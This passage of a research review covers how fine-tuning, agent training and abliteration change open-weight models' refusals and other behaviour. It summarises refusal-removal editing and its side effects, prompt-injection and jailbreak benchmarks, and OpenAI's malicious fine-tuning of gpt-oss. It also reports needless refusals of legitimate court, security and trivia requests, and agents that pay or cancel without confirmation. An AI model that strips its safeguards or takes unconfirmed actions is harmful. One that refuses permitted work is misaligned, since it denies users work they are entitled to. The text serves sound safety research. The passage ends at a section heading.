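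Safety training itself did have an effect, but across all of Plaut's training setups, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77, so a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation). Even training on both scores at once gave results on the same line, though that setup had far fewer pairs to learn from. ToolEmu gives an agent that does nothing full marks for safety on most tasks, so a higher safety score may partly reflect less action. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is ambiguous in the same way.

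### How both results can hold

The two experiments share some base releases, and the same weights can look safe in one test and unsafe in another. Phi-4 scored about 1.5 out of 3 for safety in Plaut's tests. In Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues' *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the unmodified Phi-4 refused 94% of AgentHarm's openly malicious tasks. So a model can readily refuse a criminal request and still guess a patient's dose. Hahm and colleagues mainly measured how readily models refuse, while Plaut mainly measured how readily they ask. A fine-tune could weaken either tendency without affecting the other.

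Different definitions of safety can't fully explain the conflicting results. Kovalenko and Redchych's shopping agents failed in Plaut's sense, by paying or cancelling without confirmation, and ordinary fine-tuning on tool calls made them do it more often. The agents' training resembled the training Hahm and colleagues used, which suggests that the training method matters too.

Hahm and colleagues trained their models to imitate runs that all end with the agent doing what the user asked. Plaut's method instead compares runs, and in his data a run's helpfulness had almost no correlation with its safety (R² = 0.01). The preferred runs were therefore about as cautious as the rejected ones, on average, so training did little to discourage the model from asking. A developer who rewarded only finished tasks, with no careful runs among the examples, might see less of this caution persist.

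*The Art of (Mis)alignment*, a 2026 comparison of six fine-tuning methods, reports that ORPO, a preference method, was the most effective at making models unsafe. It found that DPO was the best at making them safe again, though it also made them somewhat less useful. Plaut's results fit that pattern, since safety training with DPO worked well but made models much less useful.

The two experiments also started from different kinds of models. Plaut's models had just learned caution on agent tasks, in the same format and with the same kind of tools as in the later training. Hahm and colleagues started from models whose developers had trained refusals largely in conversation, and those refusals opened with phrases that the new format left no room for. Safety learned in the agent's own format may therefore hold up better under later training. Someone could test this by fine-tuning Plaut's safety-trained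 models on the web recordings and running both sets of tests.

Like Hahm and colleagues, anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on tool calls currently starts from the developer's release, trains on successful examples and adds no safety stage. Plaut's result is encouraging mainly for makers or developers willing to add a safety stage. His scores for unmodified models suggest that the developers' own training had instilled little of the caution his tasks require.

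### Agent training that includes refusal

Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research built such a stage with a method called MOSAIC. The agent first writes a plan and may then write an explicit safety check, which covers questions such as whether an action is reversible. It then calls a tool, gives an answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the run and gives a reason. Refusing therefore has the same format as any other action, which avoids the problem that Hahm and colleagues found with "I can't".

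The training uses about 2,000 tasks, some harmful, some harmless and some that an agent can complete in either a safe or an unsafe way. For each task the model makes four attempts, and a judge model compares every pair. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for a tie, so it can earn up to three. Its full reward is

R = comparison points + format points − length penalty

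where up to two format points reward well-formed output. Comparing whole attempts lets the judge prefer an agent that refuses at once to one that follows a planted instruction for several steps and then stops.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested the models on tasks from other benchmarks, where the same round of training improved both Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and its tool use. On AgentHarm, its refusal rate on malicious tasks rose from 74% to 87%, and its harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. It refused harmless tasks only slightly more often (15%, up from 13%) and did better on those it accepted. Its score on one category of BFCL's multi-turn conversations rose from 21.0% to 28.5%.

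The explicit check seems to matter. A version of Qwen2.5 that had the refusal tool but not the check refused only 59% of the malicious tasks. Replacing the pairwise comparisons with a separate score for each attempt gave 79%.

Phi-4 changed in the opposite direction. After the training, its refusals of harmless AgentHarm tasks fell from 43% to 19%, which made it much more useful. But its refusals of malicious tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%, its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and the success rate of attacks that planted instructions in the user's prompt rose from 19% to 28%. Agarwal and colleagues describe the training as correcting each model's main fault, which for Phi-4 was excessive caution. A derivative can therefore be less resistant to misuse after safety training than its base release was.

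Agarwal and colleagues report that two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, never refused a malicious task until they were given MOSAIC's prompts and refusal tool. This probably reflects how the software counts refusals, because GPT-4o refused half of a set of malicious agent tasks in the original AgentHarm tests without any such aid. The before-and-after results for the three open models are more informative, because the researchers changed the weights and kept the rest of the setup largely the same.

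## Abliterated models: what changes besides refusal

Training on harmless agent tasks can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, but some makers of derivatives remove them on purpose. One common method, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the internal signal linked to refusing, without ordinary retraining. It is based on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reported that suppressing this signal stopped 13 open-weight chat models from refusing harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

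Arditi and colleagues also reported little effect on the models' other abilities, and abliteration has a reputation for removing only refusals. If that were accurate, a developer's measurements of a base release, apart from those of its refusals, would still hold for an abliterated version. Developers can't count on newer models to resist the edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared newer and older releases and found no uniform increase in resistance.

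### Why people want models that don't refuse

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, by abliteration or other means, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also lists 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models. General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, security tools and document processing make up 16% each, and 92 applications are for adult role-play or stories. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could be used for good or bad ends. These shares are rough, because a language model classified the applications and 10a Labs did not check its labels against human ones.

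People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks, and models sometimes refuse to help them as a result. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams protect live systems. The models refused or deflected 12.2% of these legitimate requests, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. Students who mentioned that they had permission met more refusals (21.8%, compared with 11.6%). However, the three models date from 2024, and the only open-weight one, Llama 3.3 70B, refused just 6.6%. Only the developer can abliterate a closed model, so the case for abliteration is weaker than the average suggests.

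Refusals can also obstruct work at a court. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries, and criminal rulings may describe sexual violence in detail. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 of the most severe passages in public rulings. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of the tasks, and abliteration brought that to zero. A milder remedy, a one-sentence system prompt telling the model it was being used at the court, halved refusals in a smaller trial. Switching models was another option, since Qwen3 32B refused nothing even without modification.

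Other users hope to escape political censorship, but abliteration can leave a slant in a model's answers even when it removes the refusals. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ju-Chun Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared two models with their abliterated versions on questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko reports that the edit removed every refusal about 1989 from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but the edited model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether asked in English or in simplified or traditional Chinese.

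Researchers also want edited models to measure what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) proposed this approach in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* after finding that Llama agents with refusal removed carried out most of a small set of harmful tasks.

### Side effects in standard tests

Most evidence that abliteration changes little else comes from capability tests. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that Llama's scores for general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and following instructions changed by less than one point. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where the score fell from 71.5 to 64.4. Arditi and colleagues had also found lower TruthfulQA scores.

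That drop is hard to interpret because some of TruthfulQA's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Safety training may affect answers on these topics, so the loss may be part of the edit's intended effect rather than a separate side effect.

The intended effect also varies. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the court's Llama went from a harmful completion rate of 14.5% to 55.5%. Another abliterated version of the same Llama, which its maker had published, reached 82.5%. Knowing that a model is abliterated therefore gives little indication of how often it will complete harmful requests.

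### Decisions with nothing to refuse

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła looked for side effects in a task that the original models never refuse. The models predicted whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming weeks. Weekly share movements are close to a coin flip, so skill can hardly help. If two models are given the same evidence and one predicts a rise more often, the difference reflects inclination.

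The task came from Fafuła's own non-commercial simulation of an investment fund, in which four AI agents write briefs on a company, eight more debate its prospects in pairs, and a "research director" then makes the decision. Fafuła kept the briefs and debates fixed and reran only the director, using four models: Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an abliterated version of each. The same outside developer made both abliterated versions. All four models ran at full precision in the same software, with the same prompt.

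Each model judged 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, five times over:

60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 decisions per model, or 21,600 in all

For every decision, the model gave a direction, a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, and its confidence from 0 to 1. It also had to write a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own choice. The two original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing.

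The table shows how each abliterated model differed from its original.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls predicting a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0–1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Share of calls with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 |
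| Words such as "although" per 100 words of confession | +1.39 | +1.00 |

Out of 5,400 decisions, the edited Gemma made about 660 more optimistic calls than the original (12 percentage points), and the edited Qwen made about 400 more (7 points). Fafuła had written down a prediction of this shift before running the experiment. Decisions from the same week are not independent because they share the same news, so he estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole weeks. This gave 95% intervals of 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen.

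The rise in Polish shares over the period can't explain the gap between the two models, because both received identical briefs. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

The edited Gemma was more optimistic than the original but no more skilled at investing. Among the 20 largest companies, its calls earned an average of 0.57% in rising weeks and lost 0.61% in falling ones, while the original's results stayed near zero in both. Testing the two models only in a rising market would have made the edited one look like the better investor.

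### Confidence and the prediction that failed

Fafuła also expected abliteration to make low confidence rarer. His written plan defined low confidence as 0.45 or less, but none of the four models went that low in more than 0.2% of its decisions, so there was almost nothing to reduce, and the prediction failed. After seeing the data, he tried a cut-off of 0.60. The share of Gemma's decisions at or below that level rose from 16% to 30% after abliteration, the opposite of what he had predicted.

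The paper's most striking finding is that the same edit lowers confidence in one model and raises it in another, but the two changes differ greatly in size. Qwen's average rose by 0.109, which is substantial. Gemma's fell by 0.008, about what one would see if one decision in six moved from 0.65 to 0.60. That fall is statistically clear but small in practice. The data do rule out a uniform boost in confidence, which one might expect if the edit simply made models less inhibited.

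Fafuła treats the results on wording as exploratory because he had promised to set his list of doubt words in advance and didn't. The results also depend on which words are on the list. If words like "although" count as doubt, Gemma's confessions became more doubtful after the edit, not less. The confessions also got longer, so the same number of doubt words would give a lower rate.

Neither edited model became noticeably less consistent. In all four models, the five answers to the same question agreed with one another 91% to 95% of the time. The edited Gemma reported slightly less confidence, but its answers did not change any more often.

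### Two contaminated comparisons

When Fafuła compared uncompressed Gemma models, low-confidence answers became more common after abliteration. In an earlier pilot they had disappeared from the edited model, which suggested to Fafuła that abliteration removes doubt, but the pilot's two models had been compressed with different software. The pilot was also far less stable, with the five answers disagreeing in 45% of cases. Fafuła attributes most of that instability to the compression and a more complicated prompt.

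The second problem turned up in the main experiment. A model comes with a chat template, a file that arranges the system prompt and messages into the form the model expects. The maker of the edited Gemma had included an outdated template, which wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and turned its line breaks into visible characters. Fafuła noticed because he checked the exact text each model received against the logged token counts. He threw out the edited Gemma's whole run and repeated it with the original template.

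A faulty template distorts the results of an experiment on abliteration, but it also affects anyone who downloads the model. They get the edited weights, often compressed by someone else, along with the old template. The edit, the compression and the template may each change the model's behaviour. Fafuła's clean figures measure only the effect of editing the weights, so the whole package might differ from the base release by more or less than those figures show.

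### How far the result reaches

This study is one person's work and covers one kind of decision, in Polish, with the model playing a single role. Fafuła published all 21,600 decisions, so others can redo the analysis. They can't rerun the models because he has not released the briefs and debates.

Both edited models come from one maker, whose exact procedure is not fully public. Fafuła reasons that the opposite confidence shifts must come from the base models because the maker was the same. That follows only if the maker edited Gemma and Qwen the same way, which he can't confirm. 10a Labs attributes 192 original models to this maker, and other people have repackaged them about 1,800 times, so these results concern widely circulated models even if other makers' edits behave differently.

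Fafuła argues that the shifts can't be general damage, because the edited models followed the output format as well as before. The edited Qwen did so on every check he made, but the edited Gemma gave a concrete trigger for changing its mind in 85% of cases, down from 95%. These checks test only the form of the answer, though, and a model could fill in every field correctly even if it had become worse at weighing a bad earnings report against a good one.

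Another possibility, which Fafuła raises himself, is that the edit makes models more agreeable in general, and that their optimism about shares is one result. Ko's results give this some support. An abliterated version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt agreed more often with contradictory statements on both sides of the Taiwan question. A habit of saying yes wouldn't explain Fafuła's result, since his models chose between a rise and a fall, but a broader lean towards the positive could. Such a lean would matter well beyond finance. Asking the same models whether a project will finish on time or a repair will hold would help distinguish the two explanations.

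None of this casts doubt on the optimism shift in the two pairs Fafuła tested. The shift is large, he predicted it, and it appears in both families and among large and mid-sized companies. Its size in other abliterated models is unknown.

### Why this matters for agents

Most of an agent's decisions don't involve refusing. The disk-cleaning assistant judges whether a folder is a duplicate, whether a backup exists and whether a command worked. Fafuła didn't test decisions like these. If the model became more optimistic in making them, the owner could lose files even without a harmful request, and a test of refusals would not detect the change.

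A model's stated confidence matters when a harness uses it to choose which decisions to send to the owner. Suppose the harness sends every decision for which the model reports a confidence of 0.60 or less. On Fafuła's task, it would have sent the owner 16% of the original Gemma's decisions and 30% of the edited model's, so an owner who had set the threshold using the base release would get nearly twice as many interruptions. The edited Qwen was more confident than the original, although its predictions were no better, so a harness with a higher threshold would let more of its decisions through unreviewed.

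*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested four base releases and versions with reduced refusals as agents with tools. The 30 tasks were to find and document known flaws in small pieces of code inside a sealed environment. The table shows the share of each model's 150 attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Base release | Version with reduced refusals |
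|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Missing refusals don't explain the larger Gemma's gains, because its base release never refused in these runs. The edited version more often produced a report that named the faulty part of the code. The edited Gemma models also did better on ordinary programming tasks, so the advantage isn't specific to security work. David and Gervais don't treat the pairs as clean comparisons, because whoever edited a model may have changed more than its refusals. Different people had also compressed the two copies of the smaller Gemma, and a mismatch of this kind misled Fafuła in his pilot.

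Whatever the cause, the base release's near-zero score would have badly understated what the derivative could do. For Llama, the original's score would have overstated the derivative's ability. The abliterated version failed at using the tools in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original, so a security team that chose it to avoid refusals would have had an agent that failed in most runs.

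These experiments did not measure whether abliteration changes how often a model asks before taking a risky step. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that declining a harmful request and declining one that lacks necessary details have distinct internal signals, yet strengthening or weakening either signal shifts a model's refusals in nearly the same way. An edit aimed at refusals of harmful requests might therefore also make an agent less likely to stop when a user forgets to specify a dose. Running Plaut's risky but legitimate tasks on a base release and its abliterated version would test this.

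## An audit of derivatives people have published

Hugging Face hosts thousands of derivatives trained by strangers, often by methods they don't describe. Laboratory fine-tunes and a few abliterated pairs may not resemble these models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports an audit of published derivatives, conducted at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), and an attempt to repair them with a reusable patch.

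### From 2,688 derivatives to 14 models

Han and Takahashi started with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters released since September 2024. In January 2026 they ranked these by number of fine-tunes on Hugging Face and kept the top four: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which had 845, and models from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. They found 2,688 derivatives of the four, including separate adapters such as LoRA add-ons.

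A keyword filter cut these to 1,298 models, and a language model then checked what each model's page documented. It found the task on 1,067 pages, the method on 1,060, the training data on 362 and some safety information on 147. Only 65 pages covered all four. Han and Takahashi picked Llama and Qwen models by hand from the better-documented ones, aiming to cover a variety of tasks and methods.

The main set has 14 models. Eleven are derivatives, two are the base releases used for comparison, and one is Llama-3.2-1B before Meta trained it to follow instructions. A supplementary set adds eight derivatives of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B.

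Every model answered prompts from 15 public benchmarks, which Han and Takahashi combined into four scores from 0 to 100:

- safety, from five benchmarks of harmful requests, jailbreaks and injected instructions;
- cyber misuse, from five benchmarks of requests for help with attacks;
- needless refusal, from three sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous;
- general ability, from two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

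Higher is better on all four. For a benchmark of harmful requests,

score = 100 × (1 − harmful completion rate)

and each of the four scores is the plain average of its benchmarks. Han and Takahashi set aside about 60% of the 12,538 prompts for building the patch and used the rest for the published scores. Three judge models voted on each reply.

### The Llama group

Meta's base release, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, complied with 44% of the harmful prompts (a safety score of 55.8) and refused 73% of the harmless ones (a needless-refusal score of 27.4), averaged over benchmarks. The table shows how far the other models' scores differ from these, with a minus sign where they did worse.

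| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber misuse | Needless refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Not yet trained on instructions | −17.47 | −34.54 | +3.51 | −13.49 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | −14.16 | −29.91 | −0.77 | −12.49 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Function calling | −5.65 | +4.31 | −1.69 | −11.99 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.05 | −2.13 | +12.59 | −12.37 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −1.98 | +16.21 | +10.31 | −9.86 |
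| Abliterated | Refusal removal | −1.92 | +0.73 | −1.96 | −1.88 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Function calling | −1.09 | −4.89 | −0.89 | −8.74 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.19 | +11.57 | −0.54 | −5.38 |
| Average | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |

The average safety loss of 4.9 points includes the model from before instruction training, which is an ancestor of the base release and never had that release's refusals. Without this model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

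Two of the derivatives probably had no such refusals to lose either. Han and Takahashi measured how far one weight matrix in each model had moved from its counterpart in the base release. The distance was 18.3% for Aegis-SFT-DPO, code-instruct and the model from before instruction training, and 0.9% to 3.8% for the other five derivatives. The most likely explanation is that the makers of these two started from the earlier model, as Nous Research did with Hermes 4 14B. If so, only five models in the table show what further training or editing did to Meta's base release. Their average safety loss is 0.9 points, and they scored 5.6 points better on cyber misuse.

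The losses of code-instruct, CyberXP, APIGen-FC and the abliterated model are also too small to interpret. The safety score is based on about 1,700 prompts, and by a rough calculation the choice of prompts alone could shift the difference between two models by up to 4 points. Instruct-v2-FC, one of the two function-calling models, lost 5.65 points, so it probably did become less safe on these benchmarks.

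General ability fell most on average, but Han and Takahashi give that result little weight for the small models because the base release scored only 16.9 on the multiple-choice knowledge test. Random guessing would get about 25, so the score must partly reflect whether a model answers in a usable form.

### Why abliteration hardly showed

In the Swiss court's tests, abliteration raised a larger Llama's harmful completion rate by 41 points. The abliterated model in the audit lost only 1.92 points of safety. It also refused slightly more harmless prompts than the base release, although abliteration should reduce refusals.

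The edit to the abliterated Llama may have been weak. Han and Takahashi compared the internal signal linked to refusal in each model with the one in its base release. In the abliterated Llama, the signal's direction was essentially the same (a similarity of 1.00), and it separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before. The model still refused to write a message encouraging teenagers to take drugs. An abliterated Qwen3.5-27B in the supplementary set had a similarity of 0.57 and less than a third of the original separation, and its safety score fell by 6.35 points.

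The test conditions probably reduced the difference further. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests politely. Someone who downloads an abliterated model is unlikely to add that instruction. Also, one of the five safety benchmarks measures resistance to injected instructions, which removing refusals does not necessarily affect. The base release's low starting score matters less, because the model scored 17 points lower still before instruction training.

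Noise in the judging also shrinks the measured differences between models. The three judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of the replies they all scored from patched models. Most questions offered two possible labels, so three judges labeling at random would have agreed 25% of the time. An outside model agreed with the majority on 79% of a sample of HarmBench replies, so the judges were not simply guessing, but it agreed on only 53% for one cyber benchmark. If 21% of labels are wrong at random, a measured difference is 1 − 2 × 0.21, or 58%, of the true one, and the measured loss of 1.92 points would correspond to a true loss of about 3.3. This kind of noise can't hide a change as large as the one at the court, so a weak edit and the system prompt are better explanations.

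### The Qwen group and the larger models

The four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.7 points higher for safety than their base release, on average.

| Derivative | Purpose | Safety | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.45 | −9.01 |
| hh_harmful | Following instructions, with data labelled harmful | −2.66 | −18.62 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Screening text for rule violations | +0.46 | −23.04 |
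| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Function calling | +18.47 | −29.65 |

That average depends on Qwen3-1.7B-FC. Without it, the group would have lost 5.2 points. The model gained 18 points by refusing more prompts of every kind, including about 83% of the harmless ones, up from 54% for the base release. When asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it said it could not provide that information. Its developers used reinforcement learning with penalties related to refusals. Some of their data came from ToolACE, which was also the largest source for OculusMind's fine-tune, yet that model became less restrained. Function-calling training can evidently make a model refuse more or less.

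A test designed for chatbots can also incorrectly score a model built to screen other people's text, because such a model may not reply the way a chatbot does. When asked for the message about drugs, DynaGuard labeled the request a clear violation and then gave the verdict "No" in its own answer format, which the judges counted as compliance.

The derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.4 points safer than their base release, while those of Qwen3.5-27B averaged 2.3 points less safe. Across all four groups, 7 of the 19 derivatives scored safer, including an 8-billion-parameter model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals. The closest thing to a pattern is that all four programming models scored less safe, by 3 to 13 points. However, one of the four answered the drug request with a string of punctuation marks and numbers, which the judges also counted as compliance.

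Safety results for published medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it was fine-tuned from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

### One patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi's patch does the reverse of abliteration. It captures the safety-related signal in a base release once and stores it as a small add-on that strengthens the same signal in any derivative of that release. In the small models, the main version amplifies the signal by a fifth. The patch needs no training and takes one or two minutes to compute on a single GPU, and an operator can attach or remove it like a LoRA adapter. The table shows the average change when they added the patch to each group.

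| Group | Safety | Cyber misuse | Needless refusal | General ability | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

In the small Llama group, the patch more than made up for the average loss of safety and recovered 55% of the overall gap to the base release. It also increased needless refusals in every group, most of all in the largest models. Three of the small Llama derivatives (Vikhr, CyberXP and code-instruct) got 1 to 2 points worse overall. A more forceful version of the patch raised the Qwen group's cyber score by 26.8 points, but the patched models refused about 95% of the harmless prompts.

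The 8.5-point safety gain depends heavily on which judge is used. When Han and Takahashi used each judge alone, on a slightly smaller set of models, one gave a gain of 12.1 points and the other two each gave a loss of 0.1. Searching the replies for stock refusal phrases gave a gain of 1.2 points. They defend the majority vote and treat the sizes of these changes as only indicative, but the evidence for this gain is weak because two of the three judges showed no improvement.

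RESTA, an earlier method that also adds a fixed correction to the weights, produced the same average gain as the NICT patch on the small Llama models. It improved safety less (5.9 points) but slightly reduced needless refusals. The comparison may favour the NICT patch, because Han and Takahashi built it with other prompts from 14 of the 15 benchmarks but used RESTA with its developers' data.

A similar reusable add-on did better on laboratory fine-tunes. In *SafeGene* (2026), Wang, Kou and colleagues trained five models on tasks such as sorting news stories, which raised the models' harmful completion rates by an average of 7.7 points. Their adapter then lowered the rates by 11.5 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 18 to 26 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 3 to 8 for Llama-3-8B. Each fine-tune also needed a brief adjustment with a few examples from its task.

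Patching a model without testing it can make it less safe and less capable. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) repaired a small Llama that they had trained on 8,000 medical consultations. One method at a carefully chosen strength raised its refusals of HarmBench requests from 57.5% to 72.0%. In a separate run at full strength, the same method cut refusals to 13.5% and the model's score on medical questions from about 51% to 21%. They leave open whether their advice on choosing a repair holds for someone else's model with no training records, which is what a person downloading a derivative has.

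### Same training, different scores

Scores of this kind can change considerably even when the training data and settings stay the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets and repeated each run five times, using a different random seed each time to vary the chance elements of training. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests.

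Fine-tuning on either collection made both models fulfil more of the requests, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, two copies of Llama fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through the same data. That nine-point gap is nearly twice the average safety loss in the audit's Llama group, although the two were measured on different benchmarks.

A published derivative comes from a single training run. Its score still describes the model people download. But the gap between the audit's two function-calling Llamas (1.09 against 5.65 points) is small enough that chance variation in training could explain it, so it is weak evidence of which training method was better.

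A single checkpoint can behave inconsistently because models usually choose their words partly at random. In Fraser and colleagues' study, a Llama model refused a request for abuse aimed at Asian students and scolded the user, then wrote the abuse on another attempt. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

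The choice of benchmark can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues combined 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, it produced far fewer harmful replies than the base release on SORRY-Bench, the set of requests Fraser and colleagues had also used, but more on BeaverTails-Intent.

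The results also depend on how a test defines safety. One judge in these experiments checked for harmful content and another for compliance. In a small Llama trained on general instructions, harmful content became rarer during training while compliance became more common. A model can comply with a dubious request and still write something harmless or too muddled to be useful.

Judge models can also mistake incoherent replies for harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and it began to answer unsafe requests the same way. The judge marked many of these replies as harmful, so the model's harmful rate was 49%, compared with 27% for the base release. When they trained the same model on mathematics instead, the rate was 8%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews other weaknesses of judge models, including a tendency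 to reward style over substance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether replies are coherent, which would catch both the single letters and the punctuation in the NICT audit.

A general benchmark may also miss the harm that matters in a derivative's field. After Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit discrimination, the share of replies that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of just 24 prompts, with such replies rising from 16 to 23, so this is suggestive evidence from one small test. Seth and colleagues also cite another 2026 audit of published checkpoints, by Khan and colleagues, in which results varied between benchmarks within a single model family.

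### Which derivatives the audit represents

Han and Takahashi say their averages describe only the models they studied, which are not a random sample of Hugging Face. They favoured models with informative pages: 6 of the 11 small derivatives have pages that mention safety, compared with 147 (about 5%) of the 2,688 that Han and Takahashi started from. Documentation is uneven even among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found a model card for 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models but rules on acceptable use for only 21.2%.

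This preference does not necessarily make the sample look safer than the population. Aegis-SFT-DPO scored 14 points below Meta's base release even though its page describes content-safety training, while Vikhr, whose page has no safety note, scored 6 points above the base release. Han and Takahashi conclude that such notes poorly predict a model's score.

The audit overrepresents models with deliberately weakened refusals. They make up 4 of its 19 derivatives (21%), whereas *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face (under 2%). The audit also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

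The small size of many derivatives also limits the results, since 11 of the 19 have under 2 billion parameters. In 10a Labs' count of uncensored models and their copies, the most common size was 3 to 8 billion parameters, with 41% of entries. 10a Labs also found 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, more than twice the number of originals, and the audit includes none of them.

The audit's largest gap for agents is that it did not test models in a setting where they could act. All 15 benchmarks use fixed prompts, and the judges read only the text of each reply. In the earlier notation, the audit estimates R(w₁, s₀, u₀) − R(w₀, s₀, u₀), the effect of new weights in the original setting. CyberXP Agent never worked through a security incident, and the three function-calling models never had to act on the results of a call. Tests on unmodified models found that a model that refuses a request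 in writing may carry it out when it has tools, so Qwen3-1.7B-FC's high safety score does not show that it would refuse to open a stranger's medical record if it had a tool to do so.

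## Testing the worst derivative in advance: OpenAI's gpt-oss

The NICT audit examined derivatives that were already published. Before a model's release none exist, so a developer that wants to know how dangerous derivatives could become has to make some itself. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, although a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first. They propose that a developer fine-tune its own model to be as dangerous as possible, measure the result, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

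### Building the dangerous versions

OpenAI's team worked on the larger gpt-oss model and imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training software, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attacker, the team used the reinforcement learning system behind OpenAI's commercial reasoning models. OpenAI did not release the resulting weights.

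One version of gpt-oss refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. OpenAI trained a second version on biology tasks with a web browser, and a third at a command line on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI took its danger threshold from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared its versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had placed below High. In biology, it also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

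### What the fine-tuned versions could do

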